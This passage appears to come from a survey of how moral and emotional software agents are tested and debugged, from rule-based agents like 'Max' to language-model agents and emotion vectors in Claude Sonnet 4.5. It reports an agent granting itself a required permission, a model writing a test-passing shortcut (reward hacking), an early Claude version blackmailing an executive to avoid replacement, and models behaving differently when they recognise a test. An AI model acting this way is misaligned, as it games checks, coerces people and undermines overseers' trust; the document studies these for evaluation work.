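Correct rules are not enough if the system never checks some actions against them. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a confidential record somewhere without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself the permission that a rule required, and the system accepted it. They fixed both faults, the second by recording who had issued each permission.

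Emotional agents can raise a problem similar to the forged permission. If Max copes with shame by ranking honesty lower, as Battaglino and Damiano's extension allows, he may stop holding it as a value. His next theft then doesn't violate "one of his own values", so the first property no longer applies, and he can steal without shame and still pass the check. A designer who doesn't want this needs to check a further property, for instance that no value's priority ever falls below half its starting level.

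### What the monitors miss about motive

The monitors of Kekatos and colleagues read only the simulated world, including locations, permissions and records of past events. This is enough for their purpose because a forbidden delivery is forbidden whatever the reason for it. Their system uses observable facts to refuse a flight that misuses the medical marking. They acknowledge that whether the misuse amounts to perfidy, a war crime, depends on intention, which a monitor cannot establish.

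The same monitors would return the same verdict for the Max who asks for the sweet out of shame, the Max who fears for his dinner with Mary, and the Max with the typing error.

A trace of the agent's deliberation can separate them. The designers could state the property that whenever Max rejects stealing, it would have scored best without anticipated shame. If Max ranks honesty at 5, stealing scores 8 − 5 = 3 and asking scores 4. Without shame, stealing would score 8, so the property is satisfied. If he doesn't value honesty but expects a distress of 6 over the lost dinner, stealing scores 2 with or without shame, and the property is violated. For the Max with the typing error, stealing never appears among the options, so a second property has to require that it does. This approach works because Max's program computes its choice from the recorded numbers. If another part of the program made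 the choice and the numbers were only for display, the trace would not show his motive.

### Observing a run and intervening in it

Checking shame before an action also requires copying Max as well as the world, because his shame comes from his own appraisal. The system would have to let the copy steal the sweet and record how it reacts. This is possible in a simulation if the copy starts with the same beliefs, emotions and random numbers as Max. The prediction also depends on how Mary and everyone else in the copied world behave.

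Once a monitor blocks actions, the results reflect the agent and the monitor together, as did the planner's perfect record in the 400 runs. Anyone validating the agent's own morals therefore has to observe it without blocking its actions, or at least record the actions it proposed as well as those it carried out.

One of EthicAA's Petri nets keeps this distinction. It models a failing drone that must crash on either a village or an outpost where the human operator's relatives are. The operator and a decision program each decide where it should crash before one of them takes control. The net marks a value as betrayed when either of them decides against it, even if the other's decision prevails. A trace of Max could keep the distinction too, by recording both that he chose to steal and that the monitor stopped him.

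When the monitor blocks a theft, it also changes what Max feels and does next. He hasn't violated honesty, so under his rules he feels no shame. But he has failed to get the sweet, so he may feel distress and try again. A run with fifty blocked thefts would not violate the first property, because Max never completes a theft that he could be ashamed of.

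## Debugging: finding what caused a moral choice

When a test or monitor shows that an agent has done wrong, its designers have to debug it, which means tracing the failure (the unwanted behaviour) back to the fault (the mistake in the program or its settings) that caused it.

In the following invented example, Max has given in to a craving and eaten one of Mary's sweets, and she asks him whether he took it. If he denies it, he keeps his dinner with her, which has an importance of 3, but he violates honesty, which his designers ranked at 8. If he admits it, he loses the dinner. The sweet is gone, so admitting the theft restores nothing and brings no pride. Each plan takes one step and always works, which gives

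- denying: joy 3 − shame 8 = −5
- admitting: 0 − distress 3 = −3

Max should therefore tell the truth, but in the test he lies.

### Where a lie can start

The fault may lie at any of seven points, which the table lists roughly in the order in which the program reaches them.

| Point | How it could make Max deny the theft | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Percept | The program registers a question about Mary's sweater | Ordinary |
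| Belief | Max believes that the sweet was his own | Ordinary |
| Value at stake | The violation conditions for honesty cover theft but not false statements | Moral |
| Emotion | The program calculates a shame of 5 instead of 8 | Moral |
| Options | A typing error hides the plan of admitting the theft | Ordinary |
| Weighing | The program adds shame to the score instead of subtracting it | Moral |
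| Action | Max tries to admit it in person but can't find Mary, and the program falls back on its next plan, a note denying it | Ordinary |

The moral defects concern what Max cares about and how much weight he gives it. The other defects are ordinary errors with moral effects. To tell the two kinds apart, a tester can correct Max's information, options and actions and run the test again. If he now tells the truth, his values were not the problem. If the cause was a wrong percept or a false belief, Max did not strictly lie, because he said what he took to be true.

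The cause of an error can change how it should be classified. A false belief is a moral defect if the program adopted it to spare Max some shame. Battaglino and Damiano mention models in which agents cope with negative emotions this way, by changing what they expect their actions to lead to. But failing to recognise a value may be realistic. Kennedy points out that people forget values they hold when other pressures are more visible, so a designer might want Max to do the same.

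In *Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes*, Taverner, Cordova and colleagues propose a decision cycle with similar stages, and their design illustrates two of these faults. Before each action, the agent anticipates how it will feel if it obeys or breaks a norm. The formula for obeying adds the agent's current pleasure, on a scale from −1 to 1, to its tendency towards positive emotions, and squares the sum. If the tendency is 0.1, a miserable agent at −0.8 and a contented one at 0.6 both get 0.49, so a program could follow the formula exactly and still produce emotions that nobody intended.

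The other fault is that the printed algorithm performs an action only if the agent's reasoning returns "violate", and otherwise drops the plan. If a programmer made the reasoning return "comply" whenever no prohibition applied, the agent would never do anything, and an observer might mistake this for restraint.

Checking the early stages first makes sense, because an error there can look like an error in a later stage. In *Automating Failure Detection in Cognitive Agent Programs*, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker give the example of a rule that a robot must never put down a package outside a room. The robot may fail this test only because its belief about its location has not been updated. They wrote automated tests for 20 programs that control block-carrying robots. Winikoff, in *Novice Programmers' Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs*, had already classified 82 failures in these programs, and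 the new tests revealed 20 more, 14 of which concerned percepts or duplicate goals.

Choosing the wrong action was the most common of the original failures, with 29 cases. Of the failures that the automated tests detected, 77 per cent pointed straight to the faulty code, but wrong actions hardly ever did. In ten other programs, which had to meet more requirements, only 25 per cent of all detected failures pointed straight to the faulty code. Lying is a wrong action, so a failed moral test will probably not show what caused the failure.

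### Stepping forwards and backwards

A stepping debugger pauses the program at chosen points, displays the agent's beliefs and goals, then continues one step at a time. The debugger in *Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) lets programmers pause at a line of code or at an event in the decision cycle. Programmers need both because some changes, such as the removal of a goal once the agent has achieved it, don't correspond to any particular line. In an emotional agent, fading shame and shifting priorities don't correspond to a particular line either.

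If a programmer pauses Max when Mary asks her question, the debugger shows that he has understood it, knows that the sweet was hers and has both plans available. It also shows that honesty has a priority of 5 instead of 8, so denying scores 3 − 5 = −2, which beats the other plan's −3. This rules out several possible causes but doesn't show when or why the priority fell.

Koeman and colleagues evaluated their debugger with 94 pairs of first-year students, who used it while programming a team of robots. The students rated its effectiveness at 3.2 out of 5 on average and found stepping and inspecting the agent's state the most useful features. Koeman and colleagues conclude that programmers prefer it to a debugger based only on the decision cycle, but none of the eight questions covered that comparison. Some students complained that agents behaved differently under the debugger, because pausing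 one agent did not pause the others. Likewise, if Max is paused for long enough, Mary may leave before he can answer.

Stepping also works only forwards, and the lie may not recur in a second run. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) therefore describes a way to record each run so that a programmer can move through it in either direction. Saving every state in full reduced the number of decision cycles the agents completed per minute by about 90 per cent. Saving only the changes and the lines of code responsible for them reduced it by about 10 per cent and used roughly 5 megabytes per agent per minute.

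Recording could alter a program's behaviour, so Koeman and colleagues checked whether the same failures occurred with and without it. They ran 84 programs with one agent and 42 with three, almost 23,000 times in total. All the known failures occurred in both conditions. Every run of a one-agent program reproduced all of its failures, while programs with three agents took 11 runs on average to do so, and up to 300 in a few cases. Recording made no statistically significant difference to these numbers. The researchers left it to a future user study to test whether recording helps programmers find faults faster.

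For Max, the programmer can search the record for when the priority of honesty changed. It fell from 8 to 5 just after the theft because, under Battaglino and Damiano's coping rule, shame lowers the priority of the violated value. They don't specify by how much, so the reduction of 3 is an assumption made for this example.

### Asking why and why not

The programmer had to know what to search for. *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) describes a tool that does more of the searching. The programmer selects a step in the record and asks why the agent took it, why it didn't take another, or why it did or didn't believe something. Hindriks had proposed such questions for agent programs in *Debugging is explaining* (2012), and Winikoff defines the answers formally.

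For Winikoff, an explanation of an action is an earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented it. The tool gives the nearest such point, and the programmer can then ask about that point in turn. In the worked example, a robot holding a blue block tries to pick up another. After four questions, the programmer learns that the plan required the robot not to be holding the second block, which had been true since the start. The programmer realises that the plan should have required the robot not to be holding any block.

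Winikoff's agents use the first plan whose conditions hold, while Max chooses by comparing scores, so his designers would have to add explanations that cover numbers. If asked why Max denied the theft, the tool should report that denying it scored −2 and admitting it scored −3. If asked why he didn't admit it, the tool should report that honesty's priority would have had to be above 6. Asking why that priority was 5 would lead to the coping rule.

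The evidence that such tools save time comes from Whyline, an earlier tool that Ko and Myers built for the programming languages Alice and Java. Whyline cut debugging time in Alice to an eighth. Novices who used it in Java were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. Winikoff illustrates the agent version with a single scenario, so it is not yet clear whether agent programmers would gain as much.

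In the reverse method, which Ahlbrecht applies to BDI agents, the debugger questions the developer to locate the error. For Max, the developer would eventually have to say whether 5 is the right priority for honesty after a theft. The program cannot settle this because the answer depends on what the designers intended.

### Whether shame caused the choice

The record shows that Max expected a shame of 5 if he lied, but a program can calculate and record an emotion without using it to choose. To find out whether the shame affected his choice, the tester restores the state just before it, overwrites the anticipated shame and runs the choice again with everything else unchanged, including the random numbers. The tester has to overwrite the shame rather than the priority of honesty, because the priority can also affect other emotions, such as pride. The recording tool of Koeman and colleagues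 already lets programmers modify an agent's beliefs and goals at a past moment, so extending it to emotions seems feasible.

The table shows four replays and compares the published model with three faulty programs. One program ignores shame, one adds it to the score, and one makes Max admit the theft whenever any option has a shame above 6.

| Shame in the replay | Model's scores: deny, admit | Model | Ignores shame | Adds shame | Reacts to any strong shame |
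|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for denying (as recorded) | −2, −3 | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| None | 3, −3 | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| 10 for denying | −7, −3 | Admits | Denies | Denies | Admits |
| 10 for admitting | 3, −13 | Denies | Denies | Admits | Admits |

Replaying this run with shame set to zero does not help explain why Max lied. He lied despite his shame, so removing it only makes lying more attractive. The replay would be informative in the run that the designers intended, where honesty is at 8 and Max tells the truth. Without shame he would lie, so shame keeps him honest in that run.

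Setting shame to a high value shows whether it affects the program's choice at all. Raising it gradually also shows that the choice changes at 6, so the recorded shame was only slightly too weak. Moving the shame to the other option then shows whether Max's choice depends on which act he would be ashamed of. The last program in the table makes him admit the theft even when admitting it is the shameful act, a fault that a test would miss if it only raised and lowered the shame of lying.

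These replays change the shame that Max anticipates about lying, but he also felt shame earlier, after stealing the sweet. If the tester restores the simulation to the moment after the theft and sets that earlier shame to zero, the coping rule doesn't apply, honesty stays at 8, and Max later admits what he did. The shame he felt about stealing therefore caused the lie, while the shame he anticipated about lying was too weak to prevent it. A tester who asked only whether "shame" caused the lie could get either answer, depending on which shame they changed.

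This method relies on shame being a labelled number that the tester can overwrite. In a language model, researchers have to find and alter an internal representation instead.

### Switching off every emotion

In an ablation, the tester switches off a whole component to see what changes. Switching off Max's emotion module removes both kinds of shame along with his joy and distress, so both plans score zero. The published algorithm then keeps whichever plan it examined first, so the order of the plans determines the result. If denying comes first, Max lies with or without emotions, and the tester may conclude that his emotions played no part in the lie. If admitting comes first, he tells the truth once the module is off, and the tester may conclude that his emotions caused the lie, but won't learn which one did.

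Ablation is better suited to testing whether the module makes a difference across many situations. If switching it off changes Max's choice in 30 of 100 scenarios, the module affects those 30 choices. In the other 70, his emotions may have had no influence, or they may have favoured the plan that came first in the list anyway.

The agent also needs some way to choose once its emotions are removed. If the designers let it compare the importance of its goals, the ablation compares two decision methods instead of isolating the effect of the emotions. Removing only anticipated shame avoids this problem because the rest of the calculation still works.

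### Repairs that only pass the test

Once the programmers know why Max lied and have changed him so that the failed test passes, rerunning all the earlier tests shows whether the change has broken any of his other choices. For example, lowering the importance of the dinner from 3 to 2 is enough to make him admit the truth, because denying then scores 2 − 5 = −3 and admitting scores −2. But if an earlier test requires him to prefer the dinner to a film with an importance of 2.5, he now fails that test because he chooses the film.

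The rerun doesn't show whether the programmers have removed the original fault. In a new scenario, Max steals twice before Mary asks, and the coping rule lowers honesty from 8 to 5 and then to 2. Denying scores 2 − 2 = 0 and admitting still scores −2, so he lies again.

A narrower repair would add a rule that Max must admit the theft whenever Mary asks about a sweet. Max would then pass the failed test and probably every earlier one, since the rule applies nowhere else, but he would still lie about a stolen biscuit. The programmers therefore need new held-out scenarios as well as the old tests. The new scenarios should vary the suspected cause (here, how often Max has felt shame) as well as the names and objects.

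A more general repair would let the coping rule weaken Max's shame directly and leave honesty at 8. He would then admit the theft in both scenarios and still prefer the dinner to the film. However, this changes the model's psychology. Battaglino and Damiano based their rule on a theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman, and in their version people cope with shame by distancing themselves from their moral values. If the designers wanted a character who lies more easily after stealing, the error was in the test rather than the program.

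Repeating the tests by hand after every repair would take a lot of work, which is one reason Koeman and colleagues give for automating them. If the agent's behaviour varies between runs, the programmers also have to repeat each test many times, because an occasional lie may not appear in the first few runs.

### How far to trust an explanation

Explanations like those in Winikoff's tool come from the record of what the program did, so they are better evidence than a plausible story composed afterwards. Whether people find them convincing is a separate question. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket, and to compare five explanations. The odds that people preferred an explanation were about 11 times as high if it mentioned what the assistant valued, 2.3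 times as high if it mentioned beliefs, and 1.7 times as high if it mentioned desires.

Participants also rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each explanation was, but they had no program to check it against. If Max always said he acted as he did because he values honesty, people might like the explanation even when honesty had played no part in his choice. A tester can use replay to check an explanation. If Max says he admitted the theft because lying would have made him ashamed, he should lie when the tester removes that shame.

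Explanations from Winikoff's tool can be accurate but incomplete. When the tool explains a belief, it identifies the step that made the belief true but, to avoid overwhelming the programmer, omits everything that happened between that step and the question. Its explanations of why an agent did not believe something are partly speculative because they include steps the agent might have taken. The tool also can't detect that a condition is wrong. It answered every question about the robot and its blocks accurately, but the programmer had to notice that the plan checked for the wrong thing.

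Faults are hardest to find when rules interact. Battaglino and Damiano also propose that an agent copes with distress by lowering the importance of the goal that failed. Suppose Mary once cancelled a dinner, and this rule lowered the importance of the next dinner from 3 to 2. After the theft, denying scores 2 − 5 = −3 and admitting scores −2. Max tells the truth and passes the test, although shame has lowered his honesty just as before. Nobody is likely to ask why he gave the right answer, and the two scores would not reveal the fault if they did. Max would lie only after somebody corrected the rule for distress, and the correction would then look like the cause.

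Battaglino and Damiano recognise part of this problem, noting that anyone who implements these rules will have to balance changes to goals and values against the stability of the agent's behaviour. A tester can expose the interaction by replaying the scene with each rule switched off in turn and then with both off. Max lies only when the rule for distress is off and the rule for shame is on. Covering every combination takes four runs for two rules and would take 1,024 for ten.

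## Agents whose emotions and values come from a language model

In Max's program, a tester can overwrite the number that stands for shame and see whether Max still lies. A language model has no number labelled as shame. Developers train it on a lot of text to predict what comes next, and it plays a character by continuing a prompt, a text that describes the character and his situation. To have the model play Wallace, a designer writes that Wallace puts loyalty above honesty, describes Charlie's request for the key and lets the model write what Wallace does.

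His values are now sentences instead of terms in a formula, and nothing guarantees that the model weighs 8.5 against 7.0 consistently. There is also no declared appraisal step for a tester to pause. A designer can ask the model to write out an appraisal first, but that text is also output and may not be what determined the choice. Emotions can be in three places, and each needs a different test.

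| Where the emotion is | How a tester reads it | How a tester changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the output | Reads what the character says he feels | Rewrites the sentence and lets the model continue |
| Numbers in the surrounding code | Reads the trace | Overwrites the number, as with Max |
| Patterns of activity inside the model | Measures the activity | Strengthens or weakens the pattern |

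### Moral types written into a prompt

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts to study which moral outlook survives among simulated hunter-gatherers. Eight agents collect plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parent's moral type. Selfish agents care only about themselves, although they still have children. Kin-focused agents also care about relatives, reciprocal agents about anyone who returns their concern, and universal agents about everyone. All the agents run on GPT-5-mini (August 2025).

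To check that the agents acted in character, the researchers had GPT-5 (also August 2025) infer each agent's type from its behaviour. It was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 78 per cent without the agents' memory, and to 84 per cent without a step in which each agent checks that its plan fits its moral type. This verifies that the model followed its instructions, but doesn't show that people with these values would act this way. GPT-5 is also closely related to the model that played the agents, so the two may share a stereotype of selfishness. Human observers like Headleand's would be a more independent check.

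The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive a run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, moral types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

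Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival. The totals fit this, since selfish agents survived in only 4 of the 20 runs and universal agents in 12. They also conclude that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, because other agents don't mistake their unconditional help for a threat. The evidence for this is weaker. The researchers cite the setting with less time to talk, but reciprocal agents survived more often there. The only other evidence is the four runs with hidden types, where universal agents always survived, whereas they died out in four of the eight runs in the first setting. If hiding the types made no difference, all four extinctions would still fall in the first setting about 14 per cent of the time.

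The researchers also tried other models and other wordings, which is expensive for most such studies. In the first setting, kin-focused agents were the dominant type in six of eight runs with GPT-5-mini, seven with Qwen-3.5 and five with Kimi-K2.5 (both 2026). Changing the prompts' wording and then their structure lowered GPT-5's accuracy by only two and three percentage points, respectively. But the other three settings used only GPT-5-mini, and the rewriting test measured whether the types were recognisable, not which of them survived. New wording could make reciprocal agents slightly more suspicious while leaving them recognisable, and in a group of eight that might affect which type dies out.

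### Emotions in the code, words from the model

Designers can also keep the emotions in ordinary code. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) describes AGIMUD, a text-based game world. Each character has needs such as health and hunger, weights for ten basic values, and one current emotion (anger, fear, disgust, sadness, joy or surprise) with an intensity between 0 and 1. None of these is a moral emotion, so a character can't feel ashamed of violating its values.

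The program scores each action by how well it fits the character's values and the group's norms, then subtracts penalties for mismatched beliefs and unfairness. Emotion adds a bias to the value score, positive for joy and negative for fear or sadness. As printed, this bias depends on the emotion but not on the action, so it shifts every action's score by the same amount and cannot change which action scores highest. Emotions can still affect behaviour in other ways, for instance by changing which goals a character pursues.

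Berga tested the scoring on its own, with ten proposed actions under each of five settings. All 50 runs ended in the same action, sustainable shared harvesting, even in the setting that favoured power. Of the 41 runs with an expected answer, only 11 (26.8 per cent) produced that answer. Several peaceful actions tied for the best score, and the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, as Max's does.

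Berga suggests that the penalties for mismatched beliefs and broken norms are too severe. The published figures rule out the belief penalty as the cause. In the setting where this penalty is largest, it takes 26 points each from greedy gathering and negotiating a pact. Negotiating is ahead by 4.1 points there and by 4.2 in the balanced setting, which has no belief penalty.

The emotion module did better in its own tests, but they were easier to pass. Six kinds of event each produced the intended emotion, which Berga reports as 100 per cent accuracy. The program looks up each event's emotion in a settings file, so this result shows only that it reads the file correctly. The intensity results are more informative. Each new intensity comes 70 per cent from the current event and 30 per cent from the previous emotion, whatever that emotion was, so joy at achieving a goal is stronger just after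 anger (0.71) than from the starting state (0.67). Berga calls this carry-over realistic, but the tests include no human data to support this.

Berga then ran 45 whole worlds with 4 to 128 characters. Less healthy characters went through more kinds of activity, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.73. Berga explains this by saying that weak characters keep to fewer activities, but that would make the correlations positive. Average trust had a correlation of exactly zero with every measure of activity in worlds of every size. Trust is supposed to influence decisions, so a tester should check whether trust ever varied and whether it was connected to decisions.

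In the reported test, the language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (May 2025), narrated events in two styles and spoke for one character, but made none of the moral choices. Its narration could still change how those choices looked. The log recorded that Gwen had chosen sustainable harvesting with Thomas as her target, but the model wrote that this left Thomas "stunned and slightly injured". An observer relying on the narration would blame Gwen for an attack that never took place.

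### Simulations that stray from their set-up

When a language model controls everything an agent does, the situation that a test depends on may never arise. In *AgentDynEx*, Ma, Sahni and colleagues (2026) ran four everyday scenarios seven times each with agents built on GPT-4 (2023), and only 6 of the 28 runs finished properly. Some professors never announced the homework, so the students kept waiting. A group planning a surprise party became distracted by a bird. Newer models may fail less often, but these kinds of failure are still worth checking for.

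Some memory errors look like moral failures. In the school prom scenario, some student agents promised to go with several people because they had forgotten their earlier promises. A tester counting broken promises would wrongly record these as deceit.

In AgentDynEx, a system built by Ma and colleagues, the designer lists milestones that a run should reach and failures to watch for. Every minute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) compares the run's log with these lists. If the run has gone wrong, the system can nudge the simulation by moving an agent or having one speak. A human operator can do the same. The system can also use the log of a failed run to revise the set-up for the next. The researchers ran seven new scenarios once under each of six conditions. The table shows the average number of milestones reached, out of five.

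| Who nudged the agents | Original set-up | Revised set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.43 | 2.71 |
| A human operator | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Nudging clearly keeps runs on course. Ma and colleagues also conclude that it doesn't suppress unscripted behaviour, such as cheating or handing in work late. They found such behaviour in 60 to 68 per cent of the milestones reached, whatever the condition. But the runs with no nudging and no revision reached only five milestones in total, too few to reveal even a large reduction. The measure also records only whether anything unscripted happened, so it can miss changes in conduct. For example, if a professor reminds the class of the deadline, fewer students may hand in work late, which would change the result of a study of how often students break the rules.

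The system writes a nudged movement or remark into the simulation's record as though the agent had produced it, which creates another problem for moral tests. If a nudge made a cheating student apologise, the apology would not be evidence of remorse. The trace therefore has to mark every nudge, and the tester should exclude nudged words and actions when judging the agent's morals.

### Asking Wallace more than once

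Most language models choose each word partly at random, so a single run shows only one of the things Wallace might do. If he gives Charlie the key in 70 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 60 and 78 per cent. Reducing the randomness makes the answers more consistent but hides how close the decision was.

A tester could check some properties exactly in Max's program, but with a language model these become claims about rates. Raising the priority of honesty should never make deception more likely, but the observed rate of deception will vary a little by chance. A tester needs about 360 runs at each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 70 to 60 per cent. Contrast pairs still work if each version gets this many runs.

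Testers also have to reword the prompt and reorder its options. Suppose Wallace gives the key in 90 per cent of runs when that option is listed first and in 50 per cent when it is listed second. The average is still 70 per cent, but the order of the options affects his choice more than most moral features would. Testers should report the rate for each version as well as the average.

Testers need to reword both the story and the instructions that the software around the model adds. GPTeam, the framework on which AgentDynEx runs, included an instruction that agents had to reply whenever silence would be rude. Ma and colleagues rewrote it so that characters could ignore one another or respond aggressively if that suited their personality. A study of courtesy that kept the original instruction would have measured whether agents followed it.

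Repeating a test with a different language model shows whether the result depends on the model used. Agreement between models is weaker evidence about people, because the models were trained on much of the same text. That text may also include the test itself. The stories of Wallace, Tom and Mark were published with their expected answers in 2014, and a model might recognise them even if the characters were renamed. Testers therefore need new stories that they keep unpublished.

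The same concern applies to whole simulations. Zhou and colleagues note that their results agree with established theories of how helping relatives and returning favours can evolve. GPT-5-mini was almost certainly trained on text about those theories, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be for agents without that training.

Finally, the tester should compare Wallace's stated emotion with what he does. A model may write that he is ashamed of deceiving George only because characters in stories usually are. To check whether the stated shame affects his choice, the tester can stop the text just before the choice, make a copy in which a neutral sentence replaces the one about shame, and have the model continue each version many times. If Wallace gives the key just as often in both, the stated shame did not affect his choice. A third set of runs should not mention emotions, because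 asking Wallace how he feels may make him more scrupulous.

### When the model recognises the test

Max's program has no way to distinguish a test from any other run, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and respond by behaving differently. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which summarises research on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), gives an example from programming. The researchers asked the model to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Its correct solution was too slow. It then worked out that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists.

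A model could invalidate a moral test by exploiting a pattern in it, which is a narrower ability than recognising that the whole situation is staged. If every story in a set rewards honesty, a model that picks up the pattern can give honest answers without valuing honesty.

Staged temptations are harder to interpret. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does. On its own, a lower rate could mean that the model behaves better or that it more often recognises an artificial set-up.

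A tester can try to separate these explanations by writing two versions of the scenario that differ only in how staged they look. One might have an obviously invented company and a convenient secret, while the other might scatter the same facts through months of ordinary correspondence. If the model behaves well only in the first, it is probably responding to the staging. Its written reasoning may also mention a test, but a model can respond to a cue without writing about it, so the lack of such a remark proves little.

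### Measuring and altering emotion inside a model

If the output can mislead, a tester can look for emotions in the model's internal activity. The full study behind Anthropic's summary is by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing each one. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity, a long list of numbers at each word. For each emotion, they then calculated an "emotion vector":

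Emotion vector = average activity for that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary, they took a message in which a user claimed to have taken a painkiller and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

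A correlation doesn't show that the vectors affect behaviour, so the researchers tested this by "steering" the model, which means adding vectors to its internal activity while it runs. First, they asked the model to choose between 64 activities in pairs, presenting each pair in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Then they steered the model while it read half of the activities. On average, the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one. Because the researchers added the vectors only while the model read the words describing particular options, the experiment resembles moving Max's shame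 from one plan to another in a replay.

Steering also changed the model's conduct in the blackmail scenarios. More desperation raised the blackmail rate above 22 per cent, and more calm lowered it. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Less nervousness also increased blackmail. A tester who tried only one steering strength, or assumed that unpleasant emotions always make conduct worse, would have misunderstood the results.

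The most important result for testers comes from the programming tasks with impossible requirements. More desperation increased cheating as much as less calm did. With less calm, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters, but with more desperation its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Comparing stated emotions with actions would therefore have missed the influence of desperation in those runs. Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors for early signs of misconduct, and warns that training a model not to express emotion may teach it to conceal the representations instead of removing them.

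These experiments don't yet test moral emotion, because desperation and calm are not moral emotions. But the list of vectors includes "guilty", so a tester could strengthen that vector only while the model reads the option of deceiving George, and see whether Wallace refuses more often. Strengthening it only while the model reads the other option should have the opposite effect, as in Max's replay.

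Researchers would also need to establish whose guilt the vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and don't persistently track one character's state. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague, and later while it composed its own response. In a simulated group, a high guilt reading for one agent might therefore reflect another agent's guilt.

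Steering shows how strengthening a pattern can affect a model's behaviour, but not how often the pattern determines what the model does without steering. To measure this, a tester would take unsteered runs that ended in blackmail, repeat them with the desperation pattern removed and count how many still ended in blackmail. The findings also come from one model, and others may represent emotions differently.

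None of this shows that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of an emotional person, and state that it implies no subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions how closely the vectors resemble emotions even in function. The vectors are consistent and distinct, whereas brain activity during a human emotion varies from case to case. In animals, emotion also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, while the vectors only adjust the model's output. These differences matter if a simulation is meant to reproduce how people feel, but not if someone only wants to use the vectors to find out why an agent cheated.

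### The dispute over validation

In their 2025 review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg criticise these simulations for relying mostly on subjective judgement. They argue that more lifelike agents have not solved the old problem of showing that a simulation represents people. The same objection applies to the three systems described here. To evaluate their agents, Zhou and colleagues relied on another language model, Berga on the designer's expectations, and Ma and colleagues mainly on their own scoring. None compared the agents with measured human behaviour.

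Ma and colleagues asked five people with experience as teaching assistants to recreate situations from their own classrooms. Four found the simulation more realistic after revising it. The fifth lowered the rating from 5 to 4 out of 7, because the system had invented details and the revision made them worse. People who lived through an event are better judges than strangers, but these five had also chosen the changes, so we would expect their ratings to improve somewhat.

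One defence, recommended by Ma and colleagues, is to treat the results as hypotheses about people, not predictions. This is reasonable as long as somebody then tests the hypotheses, but it doesn't cover a study that presents its result as a finding about human evolution. Zhou and colleagues instead accept that the prompts determine how individuals behave, but point out that no prompt specifies which moral type will survive. The outcome is therefore unscripted, but it could still be an artefact of the rules, such as how much food a hunt provides or how many times agents may talk before acting.

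The best way to answer the criticism is to make the missing comparison, as Cross and colleagues did for punishment and gossip. A similar test for the simulated hunter-gatherers would use records of how real foraging groups share food, preferably ones published after the model's training ended.
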